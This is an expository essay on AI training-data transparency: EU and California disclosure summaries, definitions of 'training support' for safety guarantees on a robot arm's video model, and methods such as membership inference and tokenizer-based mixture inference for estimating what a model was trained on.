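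Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers at least eight models in the Gemini 3 Pro family. It names no datasets or scraped domains, and it describes all of post-training (the stages after pretraining that shape a model's behaviour) in one sentence.

The size ranges in the EU training-data summaries barely distinguish models. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, found SmolLM3, an open model with three billion parameters, in the same top range for text as Gemini 3 Pro. He also notes that providers report whether they used a kind of source but never how much of it, and that nobody audits the answers.

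Compliance has improved from almost nothing. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and found five summaries by 12 January 2026. Two of the three work at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which now tracks the filings. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published five days after the AI Office gained the power to fine providers, reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls.

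By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 training-data summaries and 46 models that lacked one. The lab had graded 64 of the summaries. Only 11 of those got a B+ or better for usefulness, and GPT-6 Astra's got a D+.

The 46 missing summaries include those for Veo 3.1, Sora 2 and four of Google's Gemini Robotics models, which are close to what a builder would want for the arm program. ByteDance has filed a summary for its video generator Seedance 2.5, which received a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Cosmos and Genie, the models used in NVIDIA's and Waymo's simulators, are on none of the tracker's lists.

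The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and at least one entry looks doubtful. The list includes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google counts among the models its family summary covers. Some other missing summaries are not legally due yet, because providers have until August 2027 to file for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Veo 2, the model in the robot-policy experiment, is one of those models.

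A firm that becomes a provider by adapting someone else's model only has to describe the data it added and name the original model. A company that turned Sora 2 into a kitchen simulator could meet the rule by describing its own kitchen videos and naming Sora 2, for which the lab has found no summary.

Regulators can see more than the public can. Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that since August the Commission can demand documentation and run its own evaluations. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A verifier with such access might learn the mix of training data sources, but the resulting guarantee would rest on facts nobody else could check.

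Since January 2026, California's own disclosure law has required a high-level summary in twelve categories. A federal court rejected xAI's challenge to the law in March, and xAI is appealing. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that even detailed lists of contents would leave out how and why developers chose the data. For instance, nobody outside the companies knows how their crawlers decide which pages to fetch first, and research on crawlers has found that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. Orr is concerned with accountability, but the point applies equally to guarantees. To justify treating a corpus as a sample from some distribution, one would need to know the selection rule, which a list of contents does not supply.

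### What a searchable corpus can answer

A few developers release the corpus itself. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, publishes the training data of its OLMo models along with the weights, code and intermediate checkpoints. The Swiss AI Initiative has published the scripts that prepare the data for Apertus, and its EU summary earned an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Hugging Face has published the data mixture for SmolLM3. The models in Maynard's collection from such open laboratories are trained only on text, so they do not yet give the arm program a video component with a known corpus.

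Nobody can read trillions of tokens, so researchers build an index. Infini-gram, a search tool from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute, uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other. One binary search finds the first, another finds the last, and their positions in the list give the count. Each step halves the part of the list left to search, so each search of a ten-trillion-token corpus takes about 44 steps.

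With such an index, a tester can check exactly whether, and how often, a string such as a benchmark question occurs in the corpus. Companies fail to disclose this overlap between benchmarks and training data, but anyone can measure the verbatim part of it when the corpus is released.

A verifier, however, needs to know which situations the corpus describes. Suppose a robot arm lifts a bag of flour by one corner. A search for "the bag of flour split" finds that phrase in recipes, jokes and novels, but misses accounts that use other words, such as "flour went everywhere". The corpus may therefore describe the situation even if the search finds no matches. If the search finds many matches, they may come from one page that many websites copied, and they do not show that the model learned how much weight the paper can bear.

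Exact search is even less useful for video. Two cameras that record the same falling mug produce no identical frames, and recompressing a file changes its pixel values. Engineers can instead use a second neural network to turn each clip into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that clips with similar content get similar numbers. A search then returns the nearest training clips and their distances. The distance form of the guarantee requires such distances, but they depend on what the second network encodes as similar. It may give nearly the same embedding to a full pan and an empty one, although only the full pan can scald a child below it.

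No corpus can contain every situation separately. If a scene has ten features that matter, such as the object, its load and the person's posture, and each can take ten values, there are ten billion combinations, 25 times the number of videos used for Cosmos 3. Whether a corpus covers a new combination depends on which differences the model can safely ignore, and no index lists those.

### What blurs even a good record

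A list of sources describes the data a developer collected, but filtering can change that data a great deal before training. The EU template covers the removal of illegal content but not selection meant to make the model more capable. Some filters remove examples of the events that a safety proof is about. Google states that its filtering may exclude violent content. If the developer of a video model did the same, clips of people getting hurt would be rarer in the training data, and the model might underestimate how often a moving arm causes an injury. A verifier who knew only the sources would have no reason to expect this error.

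Developers also train on some data more than once. If a curated set makes up 1% of a corpus, and the developer trains on it ten times and on everything else once, it supplies about 9% of what the model processes. Estimating the density of the curated data from the corpus alone, without the training schedule, would therefore give a value about nine times too low. The developers of the Pythia models avoided this problem by releasing the exact order of the training data as well as the data itself.

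The distance form needs the component's error at each training point, measured against what really happened next, but a synthetic clip generated by another model has no real outcome to measure against. If the generator let a mug pass through the table and the component learned to predict this perfectly, the component's training loss on that clip would be zero even though its prediction was physically impossible. Cosmos 3 trained on both real and synthetic videos, so even a full copy of its corpus would be of limited use to a verifier without labels that separate the two.

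In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student's corpus can be entirely public while the knowledge in it comes from a teacher with undisclosed training data. Under the EU template, providers should name the generating model and link to its summary where one exists, but readers can't trace the data far this way. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate data for GPT-6 Astra, along with specialised internal and third-party models that it does not name. Google reports that it used the Gemini 3 family to generate synthetic data for the Gemini 3 Pro family, so a reader looking for the generator's summary ends up at the same document.

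Post-training by reinforcement learning has no fixed corpus. The model produces attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The data depend on the model's current state, so a developer can log them but cannot list them in advance. A complete log would record the grader's preferences, which may not match how the world behaves. If graders favour videos that look smooth and plausible, a component may learn to show the person's hand moving clear of the arm, whether or not real hands do.

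## Whether a web-scale model has a well-defined training support

A verifier cannot measure distances to data that a developer keeps private. Suppose the developer of the arm program's video component disclosed every clip, the training schedule, the filters, and labels that separate real footage from synthetic. It might still be neither true nor false that a particular scene lies inside the training support, because nobody has defined which region "training support" refers to. In that case, disclosure alone could not make a support-restricted guarantee work.

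The literature on unfamiliar inputs treats this as a difficulty. The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) calls the term "out-of-distribution" fuzzy. Another survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), leaves the distribution to be defined for each application.

### Four candidate definitions

The candidates are easiest to compare when the input is a single number. Suppose a component predicts how far a mug slides when the arm pushes it, and its only input is the force of the push, from 0 to 10 newtons. The developer trained it on 1,000 clips, with forces spread evenly between 2 and 4 newtons.

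An input is in the mathematical support of a distribution if every neighbourhood of it, however small, has positive probability. For the clips here, the support is the range of forces from 2 to 4 newtons. If one clip in a thousand, on average, comes instead from a noisy source in which any force from 0 to 10 newtons is equally likely, the support grows to that whole range, although a corpus of 1,000 clips will contain, on average, less than one clip outside the old range. A web-scale corpus probably contains some corrupted files and random static. If its distribution gives even a tiny probability to uniform noise, every possible camera frame is in the support, so a guarantee for the support would have to cover all of them and would be false.

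This definition is useful in impossibility proofs. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, considers a region that has zero probability in training and positive probability in use. Two possible worlds can agree outside the region and have opposite outcomes inside it. The training data are the same in both worlds, so a learner given only those data produces the same model, which must be wrong inside the region in at least one of them. In the noisy mug example, forces above 4 newtons have a training probability of 0.0006, so the proof no longer applies to them, even though the training data provide hardly more information about hard pushes than before.

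The opposite extreme is to count only the finite corpus as the support. The 1,000 recorded forces have a total length of zero on the number line, so the arm's next push will almost certainly match none of them. A guarantee that covers only those forces would be true but useless for the arm.

Exact matches are more common in text, but someone still has to decide what counts as the same item. To check whether test questions occurred in their training data, OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4, while Meta looked for shared runs of eight tokens for Llama 3. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested how much such rules matter in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained language models and collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy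 of these passages from the training text and trained a new model from scratch. It still completed about 40% of them. Some of these had near-duplicates or shorter fragments in the corpus, and others followed a predictable pattern such as counting. When the team also deleted text that overlapped only partly with the passages, the share fell to about 1%.

A third definition counts an input as inside the support if some training item lies within a distance r of it. With r = 0.05 newtons, the mug region runs from about 2 to 4 newtons with almost no gaps, and a stray noise clip adds a strip only 0.1 newtons wide. This is close to what people usually mean by "near the training data", and Knuth and colleagues build their trusted regions this way. However, it requires choosing a distance measure and a radius.

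The last candidate is a density threshold, which the autonomous-driving survey uses. Under this definition, an input is out of distribution if its probability under the training distribution is below some small ε. In the mug example, the density is about 0.5 per newton between 2 and 4 newtons and 0.0001 elsewhere, so any threshold between these two densities gives the intended region and excludes the noise.

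A region defined as the inputs whose density exceeds a threshold depends on how an engineer records those inputs. Suppose the training clips show arm speeds spread evenly from 0 to 1 metre per second. The density is 1 at every speed, so a threshold of 0.8 includes them all. Another engineer records the square of the speed, because the energy of an impact depends on it. The density of the square q is 1/(2√q), which falls to 0.5 at full speed, so the same threshold now excludes every movement faster than 0.625 metres per second, even though the clips and the component's predictions are the same. The second engineer could lower the threshold to include the faster movements, but the data don't determine which threshold is right.

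*Contextures* (2025) argues that a pretraining set is so large that test samples are very unlikely to be missing from it. Whether this is true depends on the definition of support. The claim is plausible but almost uninformative for the mathematical support. It is false for the finite corpus in the case of video, where exact matches almost never occur. Under the other two definitions, the answer depends on the radius or the threshold.

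### The case for "undefined"

A sceptic might say that these definitions are all attempts to measure something that does not exist. One premise is that nobody drew the corpus from a distribution. Engineers scraped it, bought parts of it, filtered it and generated some of it with other models. Zhao's abstraction suggests a reply: pretraining data come from a mixture of sources, in which source j has the distribution P_j and the weight α_j,

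P_pre = α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + … + α_M P_M

and a mixture of distributions is itself a distribution. This moves the problem down a level, because ten years of uploads to a video site are not independent draws from anything either. A better reply is that training does involve one real random process, in which the training program picks items from the corpus with probabilities that the developer can write down. That distribution certainly exists, but its support is just the finite corpus. The sceptic's premise is therefore damaging to the density threshold, which needs probabilities for clips the developer never collected. It does no harm to the widened corpus, which needs only the locations of the clips it contains.

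The sceptic can also point to the separate stages of training. Wang and colleagues define an input as out of distribution with respect to stage k if it is unlikely under that stage's distribution "in some specified sense", such as having a density below a threshold τ_k or lying outside an estimate of the support. The input is out of distribution for the whole foundation model if this holds for some stage relevant to the task. Their example is a coding instruction in an unusual format. Pretraining may have covered similar code but instruction tuning may not have covered the format, so the model fails to follow the instruction even though it has the knowledge.

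This answers the premise, but if an input counts as outside whenever it is outside any relevant stage, only the overlap of the stages' supports remains. For the arm, pretraining supplied crowded kitchens with no robot in them, and fine-tuning supplied robots at tidy laboratory benches. A robot in a crowded kitchen may be in neither, and the overlap may be nearly empty. A more generous rule would accept an input if any stage covered it, but later training can damage what a model learned earlier. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, using CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. The pretrained model classified 98% of 8,621 test pictures correctly. One fine-tuning method corrected 70 of its errors and introduced 179 new ones. The loss of accuracy is small, but it shows that the final model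 may not handle an input just because an earlier stage included it.

Another premise is that the program's inputs differ in kind from what the corpus contains. Every input in the arm program includes the arm's new position, which a web video does not record. The distance between such an input and a web video is undefined until someone writes an encoding that maps both into the same space. An encoding that compares only the frames cannot distinguish an arm that is about to stop from one that is about to swing at full speed, although very different frames should follow. If the encoding also includes the position, it excludes every clip without one and leaves only the robot data from fine-tuning. The length of the history raises a similar problem. After half a minute, the input holds about 300 frames, all but the first generated by the component. The corpus might contain something close to the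 last frame but nothing close to the whole sequence.

Engineers who certify safety-critical systems have tried to avoid this problem. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) discusses a vision system that helps an aircraft land. The relevant distribution could be defined as all feasible pictures of a runway during an approach, rather than as the training distribution. This would make clear what "in distribution" means, and for the arm the equivalent would be all feasible views of its table. However, the definition does not show where the component works, because no finite training set covers all such pictures. For this reason, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes the part of the world in which a system must operate safely from the part that is in distribution for its model,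 since the two need not coincide.

Finally, the sceptic can say that the metric is a free choice, and that any two scenes are close under some metric and far apart under another. Such choices matter a lot even when every image is available, as in LAION, a public collection of captioned images from the web. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) set out to divide some 200 million LAION images into natural pictures and "renditions" such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They labelled 19,000 images by hand and trained classifiers to sort the rest. At the default thresholds, 25% of the images were ambiguous and 14% were renditions. When the team raised the thresholds so that each classifier was right in 98% of the cases it accepted, the ambiguous share rose to 64% and the renditions fell to 8%. In an earlier paper, Mayilvahanan and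 other colleagues had declined to draw this boundary at all, asking whether a domain of sketches should include tattoos, or small drawings on objects in photographs.

Any metric is mathematically allowed, but a guarantee based on the distance bound is useful only if the component's error changes slowly as inputs move apart in the chosen metric. A metric that places a full pan next to an empty one fails this condition if the component predicts the empty pan well and the full one badly, because the error then changes sharply over a tiny distance. Measuring the error can therefore rule out a bad metric, but this requires inputs with recorded true outcomes. A list of training items alone is not enough to determine which metric is suitable.

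### A definite claim, relative to four choices

None of these premises shows that there is no fact of the matter. They show that the phrase "near the training data" is incomplete, in the way that "within ten minutes of the hospital" is incomplete until someone says whether by car or on foot. The missing parts are the training stage k, an encoding φ, a metric d and a radius r. Once they are fixed, the training support is the set

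S(k, φ, d, r) = { z : d(φ(z), φ(x)) ≤ r for some item x in the corpus of stage k }

and anyone with the corpus can compute whether a given scene z is in it.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that truly out-of-distribution data can be hard to define for massively pretrained language models, so its experiments begin with a small model trained from scratch. The model is trained on TinyStories, a set of stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typing errors. It reads the text one character at a time, so misspelling a word doesn't change how it is split up. A story with typing errors is therefore fairly clearly outside the training data.

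For a web-scale component, verifiers can make the four choices in very different ways. Suppose a person leans over the table while the arm carries a full pan. One verifier uses the pretraining corpus and an embedding that captures a scene's general appearance, and finds thousands of neighbours among the cooking videos. Another uses the fine-tuning clips and an encoding that includes the weight in the gripper, and finds none. Neither has made a mistake, so a certificate that states only that the scene is "in distribution" provides little information.

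The choice of radius can determine whether a corpus covers every possible scene or almost none. In one example, ten features describe each scene, each feature runs from 0 to 1, and a scene is near a clip if every feature differs by at most r. If r is one fourteenth, a clip covers a seventh of the range of each feature, so 7¹⁰ or about 282 million well-placed clips would cover every possible scene. A corpus of 400 million videos could therefore cover them all. If r is half as large, each clip covers 1/1,024 of its former volume, and the same corpus could cover at most 0.14% of possible scenes. A developer who chose the radius after seeing which value made the proof work could get almost any answer. Fixing all four choices beforehand and publishing them is much safer.

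Even a fully specified region gives no guarantee unless the error bound holds inside it. Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to connect the region to the bound. They built fine-tuning sets that shared no long run of tokens with a chosen passage but still taught a model to complete it word for word, for instance by including many shorter overlapping pieces. They argue that the main fault lies in comparing a passage with training items one by one, rather than in the choice of distance, because any such comparison ignores information that the items carry jointly.

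### Whether support is the right quantity

Training support may be the wrong thing to ask about, however carefully it is defined. In a hypothetical example, two companies train a video component on different corpora, one full of kitchens and the other full of workshops, and by coincidence end up with identical weights. The two components make the same predictions, and therefore the same errors, on every input. Yet a kitchen scene is inside the training support of the first and outside that of the second. If "small error inside the training support" is true of the first component and false of the second, the difference cannot be due to their behavior.

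The thought experiment requires only that two different datasets can produce the same model, which is common for simple models. A model that always predicts the average of its training data predicts 3 after training on the values 2 and 4, and also after training on 1 and 5. For neural networks, the closest results come from research on unlearning, in which a developer tries to remove the influence of particular data from a model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that, for a standard training method that updates the weights from small batches of data, one dataset can sometimes stand in for another, which the paper calls forging. Corpora are not generally interchangeable, however. *The Measure of Deception* (2025), a later analysis of forging, observes that even minor changes to training data can produce qualitatively different models.

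A defender of training support can reasonably reply that it is evidence of low error, which is valuable because nobody can measure the component's error on every scene. But the corpus then becomes one possible source of points where the error is known. The distance bound works with any such points, so a verifier could use both companies' clips in it, whichever set produced the weights.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) studied a CLIP model trained on LAION. For each test picture, they found the most similar training image, judging similarity by the embeddings of another CLIP model. The model's accuracy was 35% on sketches with no close counterpart in the corpus and up to 69% on sketches with a near-duplicate. Similarity to the training data clearly helps predict the model's accuracy.

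The researchers then changed the training data. They added ImageNet, an older and much smaller dataset made up mostly of photographs, to their 200 million web images. They then removed 8.3 million web images, until no test sketch had a closer neighbour in the large set than in ImageNet alone. Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%, whereas the researchers would have expected about 14% from a model trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs. The two training sets led to very different errors even though each sketch was equally far from its nearest image in both. If the support is everything within some radius of a training image, each sketch would be inside both supports or outside both, whatever the radius. Models with identical weights but different training data, by contrast, would have different supports and make the same errors.

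The 2024 experiment on renditions shows that coverage matters. Removing close neighbours had left millions of other sketches and paintings in the corpus, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on 57 million natural images with practically no renditions. Its accuracy on renditions was 17.8%, compared with 39.6% for a model trained on a random sample of the same size from the full corpus. On natural images, the first model was slightly better. The presence of sketches in general thus seems to matter much more than the presence of a sketch of a dog. The number of sketches needed also depends on the rest of the corpus, a dependence that a rule based on the nearest training item cannot express. A model with more natural images reached the same accuracy on renditions with far fewer of them.

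Small models with fully known training distributions show the same thing more clearly. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), a transformer learns to infer a linear function from examples in its prompt. Each function corresponds to a direction in space, and pretraining covers only the directions within a certain angle of a fixed axis. Once that angle reaches about 120 of the possible 180 degrees, the model does well in all directions, including those outside its training support. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise reports negligible error in regions where the pretraining density is zero. It suggests this happens because the test functions are combinations of functions from training. When the test functions were not such combinations, the error grew as the test distribution moved away from the training distribution.

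Models also fail on inputs inside their support, which is worse for safety. The survey on safety assurance gives the example of a model that was tuned for the best overall score but did not learn a particular traffic sign. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) concludes that a monitor should look for inputs outside the model's scope, meaning those the model gets wrong. The paper argues that this would remain a separate problem even if the training distribution had an unambiguous boundary. A monitor that enforced the boundary would reject unfamiliar inputs that the model handles well, which would reduce availability, and accept familiar inputs that it gets wrong, which can be catastrophic.

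Teterwak and colleagues asked whether it matters more that similar data were in the pretraining corpus or that the model learned them well. They started from a CLIP model trained on LAION, a public corpus. Before any fine-tuning, they computed an alignment score for each test picture, which is the similarity between the model's embedding of the picture and its embedding of the correct label, such as "a photo of a dog". They discarded pictures scoring below 0.15, because many had wrong labels, and those scoring above 0.4, because many contained the label as written text. They called the remaining pictures "in-pretraining" if they scored above 0.21 and "out-of-pretraining" otherwise. These names are misleading, because the score measures how well the model had learned to match a picture with its label, not whether the picture was in the corpus.

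The team tested twelve fine-tuning methods and combinations of methods on five collections of images, each time holding back one domain, such as sketches or a particular wildlife camera. CLIPood, the best single method, averaged 84.7% accuracy on in-pretraining pictures and 57.1% on out-of-pretraining pictures. The gap was between 24 and 30 percentage points for every method. Without fine-tuning, the original model scored 79.0% and 48.1%. The team also split the pictures by their similarity to the nearest image in the pretraining corpus. This gap was much smaller, with an average accuracy across the five collections of 76% for pictures with a close neighbour and 70% for the others. In one collection, the pictures without a close neighbour did better. The team also checked by hand and found exact duplicates of some test pictures in LAION.

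The poorly aligned pictures could be classified. A model that also trained on examples from the held-back domain reached 75.8% on them, and on the wildlife cameras it reached 83.2%, against 19.9% for CLIPood. In many of the difficult pictures the labelled object was small, such as a car in front of historical architecture. This is worrying for the arm program, where the most important object may be a few fingers at the edge of the frame. Finding many pictures of hands on tables in the training corpus would not show that the component had learned to notice those fingers.

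The comparison somewhat unfairly favours the alignment score. Without fine-tuning, CLIP classifies a picture by choosing the label whose embedding is most similar to the picture's, so a picture with high similarity to its correct label is likely to be classified correctly. The team also set the threshold at 0.21 because accuracy begins to rise there. The result is therefore stronger evidence that nearness to the corpus predicts accuracy poorly than that alignment predicts it well.

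Replacing training support with performance also introduces a circularity. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer for many applications and proposes a definition based on whether one can rely on the model's prediction for an input. Under such a definition, a promise that the component is accurate on in-distribution inputs is true by definition, so it is useful to the verifier only if some test can place an input inside the trusted region before anyone knows the outcome. The alignment score cannot serve as that test, because computing it requires the correct label, and the arm program calls its component because nobody yet knows what the next frame will show.

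## Inferring the training data from the model

When a developer does not disclose its training data, a verifier can try to infer it from the finished model. Membership inference tries to decide whether a particular item was in the training corpus. Mixture inference tries to estimate the make-up of the whole corpus, such as how much of it was code. A method can do well at one and badly at the other. For example, it might accurately estimate the share of code but be unable to tell whether a particular file was included.

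### Testing a single item

Training lowers a model's loss on the items in its corpus, so the simplest membership test counts an item as a member if the model's loss on it is low. But the loss can also be low because the item is easy to predict. Almost any language model predicts a standard software licence well, whether or not it trained on that copy. The tester therefore needs a baseline, which is the loss expected on the same item from a model that never trained on it.

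One of the strongest tests, the likelihood ratio attack or LiRA, gets this baseline by training other models. The tester takes a large pool of items and trains many reference models in the same way as the target, each on a random half of the pool. For any given item x, about half of the reference models have trained on it. The tester fits a normal distribution to the losses on x among those models and another to the losses among the rest, and computes

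Λ(x) = p_in(ℓ) / p_out(ℓ)

where ℓ is the target model's loss on x, and p_in and p_out are the two fitted densities. Suppose the losses average 2.9 for the models that trained on x and 3.0 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. A target loss of 2.85 then gives a ratio of about 2.7, which is weak evidence of membership. If the standard deviation were 0.02, the same loss would be practically conclusive.

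For large models the evidence is usually weak, because training on one item barely changes the loss on it. Developers often train on most of a corpus only once or a few times, and many other items contain nearly the same information. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 language models, with 10 million to a billion parameters, on web text. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. When the models made a single pass over an amount of text suited to their size, LiRA with 128 reference models always had an AUC below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553.

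The most confident predictions were better but still unreliable. Of the 1,000 items that scored highest for a model with 140 million parameters, 713 were members. That model was trained on about seven million items, half of the pool, so at this threshold the test identifies about 0.01% of the members and wrongly flags about 0.004% of the non-members. Predictions for individual items were also unstable. On average, LiRA identified a member with a probability of 0.543, but for a given item this probability typically varied by 0.14 between target models that differed only in which random half of the pool they were trained on.

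Repetition makes detection much easier. When a model of the same size trained on only 524,000 items, the AUC rose from 0.604 after the first pass to 0.944 after the third and to nearly 1 after the thirteenth. A small curated set that a developer repeated many times may therefore be detectable even if the rest of the corpus is not.

LiRA is impractical for someone who adopts a video component, because it requires training dozens of comparable models on data like the developer's. That takes a developer's budget and some knowledge of the data the adopter is trying to infer. Hayes and colleagues present their results as an upper limit on what tests that need less compute could achieve.

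### Benchmarks that separate old text from new

Researchers had earlier reported an AUC of about 0.8 on large language models for several tests that need less compute. They did not know the training corpora, so they counted Wikipedia pages about events before a model's training cutoff as members and pages about later events as non-members. But these two groups also differ in content. A page about a later election contains names and facts that are new to the model, which raises the loss, and anyone could sort many of the pages correctly just by reading the dates. Hayes and colleagues note that the tests often barely beat guessing when researchers took members and non-members from the same distribution.

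Researchers still use benchmarks of this kind. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects the loss for the model's predictive entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A low loss is little evidence that a text was in the training data when the model is nearly certain of the next token, but stronger evidence when many tokens are plausible. The score is the loss minus half the entropy, averaged over the first occurrence of each distinct token.

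Ke and colleagues tested the method on five open models with 2.7 to 20 billion parameters. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it found 22.0% of the members in WikiMIA, a benchmark of dated Wikipedia pages, and 14.4% in a similar benchmark made from Stack Exchange posts. Using the loss alone, they found 12.2% and 9.3%. Both benchmarks separate members from non-members by date, so the rates would probably be lower if both groups came from the same period. Ke and colleagues describe MIMIR, which takes both groups from the same sources, as more challenging.

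Even at face value, these rates leave a lot of doubt. If an item has a 50% chance of being a member, a negative result on WikiMIA lowers this only to 45%, because the test misses 78% of members. If only 1% of a collection's items are members, a positive result raises an item's probability of being one from 1% to about 4%. Both calculations assume that the tester knows the false-positive rate. To measure it, the tester needs items that were certainly not in the corpus but otherwise resemble those that were, and Hayes and colleagues call this an unresolved problem in practice.

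Better access to the model's outputs would not help much. Ke and colleagues' method needs the probability of every token, which some commercial interfaces hide. But *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that does not need output probabilities and, at a false-positive rate of 1%, finds about as many members of the training data as tests that use them.

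Even with a perfect membership test, a negative result would not show that the corpus contained nothing similar to the tested text. Ke and colleagues point out that a text that was not in the corpus can overlap heavily with texts that were. Liu and colleagues trained models that could complete many passages even after the team had deleted every exact copy from the training data.

A positive membership inference result identifies a training point, but testers can only test clips they already have, so the method cannot locate the training point nearest to a new scene. Membership also makes no difference to the distance bound, which works just as well with measured clips that were not in the training data. Membership inference is more relevant to whether a clip is fair test data, since a component may do unusually well on clips it trained on.

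### Reading proportions from a tokenizer

Mixture inference has been much more accurate, at least for text. Most developers build a language model's list of tokens with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text into a new token. The ordered list of merges records which pair was most frequent at each step. Developers release this list with open models, and often with closed ones so that customers can estimate what a query will cost.

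*Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to turn the list into proportions. In an invented example, the text is a mixture of English and program code, and α is the share of English. The table shows how often each pair occurs per thousand characters.

| Pair | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| t, h | 30 | 8 |
| i, n | 24 | 10 |
| semicolon, line break | 0 | 40 |

If the first merge was "t, h", this pair must have been at least as frequent in the mixture as the semicolon and line break:

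30α + 8(1 − α) ≥ 40(1 − α), so α ≥ 0.52

If the second merge was the semicolon and line break, that pair must in turn have been at least as frequent as "i, n":

40(1 − α) ≥ 24α + 10(1 − α), so α ≤ 0.56

Two merges have narrowed the share of English to between 52% and 56%. A real list has tens of thousands of merges, and each gives an inequality for every pair that was less frequent at that step. Some of these inequalities conflict because the investigator counts pairs in sample texts, not in the developer's data. Hayase and colleagues therefore penalize violations instead of forbidding them, and use linear programming to find the proportions with the lowest total penalty.

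They tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. For mixtures of five languages, the typical error in a language's estimated share was about 0.02 percentage points. For mixtures of five kinds of English text (web pages, books, code, Wikipedia and academic papers), it was about 1.3 percentage points. For commercial tokenizers, the method gave an estimated non-English share of 39% for GPT-4o and an estimated code share of 63% for GPT-3.5.

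These estimates describe the text used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the pretraining corpus. For example, Meta copied the first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's, so those merges reflect OpenAI's data rather than Meta's. Hayase and colleagues had to base their estimate for Llama 3 on the remaining 27,744 merges.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, extend the idea from broad categories to single tokens. Tokens from early merges tend to be frequent, and the team found that frequency falls with position in the merge list in much the same way for very different corpora. They fit several curves to this relationship in known corpora, some for tokens that are common for their position and some for rare ones. To estimate a token's share of a hidden corpus, they average the curves'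 values at its position, giving more weight to values that many tokens in the known corpora have.

In the best controlled case, the mean relative error was 3.00%. On the released tokenizer of SmolLM, an open model with a public corpus, it was between 5.72% and 5.78%. Copying the share of the token at the same position in a known corpus gave errors of 7.7% to 10.5% on the SmolLM tokenizer, so much of the method's accuracy comes from the regular shape of the curve of token share against position. The method works only for byte-pair encoding.

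A verifier could use such proportions for one thing, which is to limit the average error within a group of inputs. If the average error over the whole training distribution is R and the group makes up a share p of that distribution, the average error within the group is at most R/p. For example, if R is 0.001 and kitchen scenes make up 5% of the distribution, the average error on kitchen scenes is at most 0.02. But someone still has to establish R, and Finzi and colleagues needed the training data to do that. The dangerous groups are also much narrower than a language or a topic.

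The proportion of each kind of text in a corpus does not show how far a particular situation is from the training data. Two corpora may each devote 5% of their text to cooking, and their tokenizers could be nearly identical, even if only one corpus describes a child on a stool beside a hot pan.

### Estimates from the weights

Someone with a model's weights can also examine its internal representations, the lists of numbers it converts each piece of text into. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith et al., 2025) uses these representations to estimate how often a term occurred in the training corpus.

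Given the words "Miles Davis plays the", a model computes a representation s of the musician in one of its middle layers and, many layers later, a representation o from which it produces "trumpet". The computation in between is complicated, but for some relations a simple linear formula, o ≈ Ws + b, approximates it for nearly every subject. Researchers test a formula by using it to edit the representation of Miles Davis so that the model should answer "guitar", and counting how often such edits work. In the open OLMo models, the success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subjects and objects of a relation occurred together in the training corpus. The success rate was consistently high once subjects and objects had occurred together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B.

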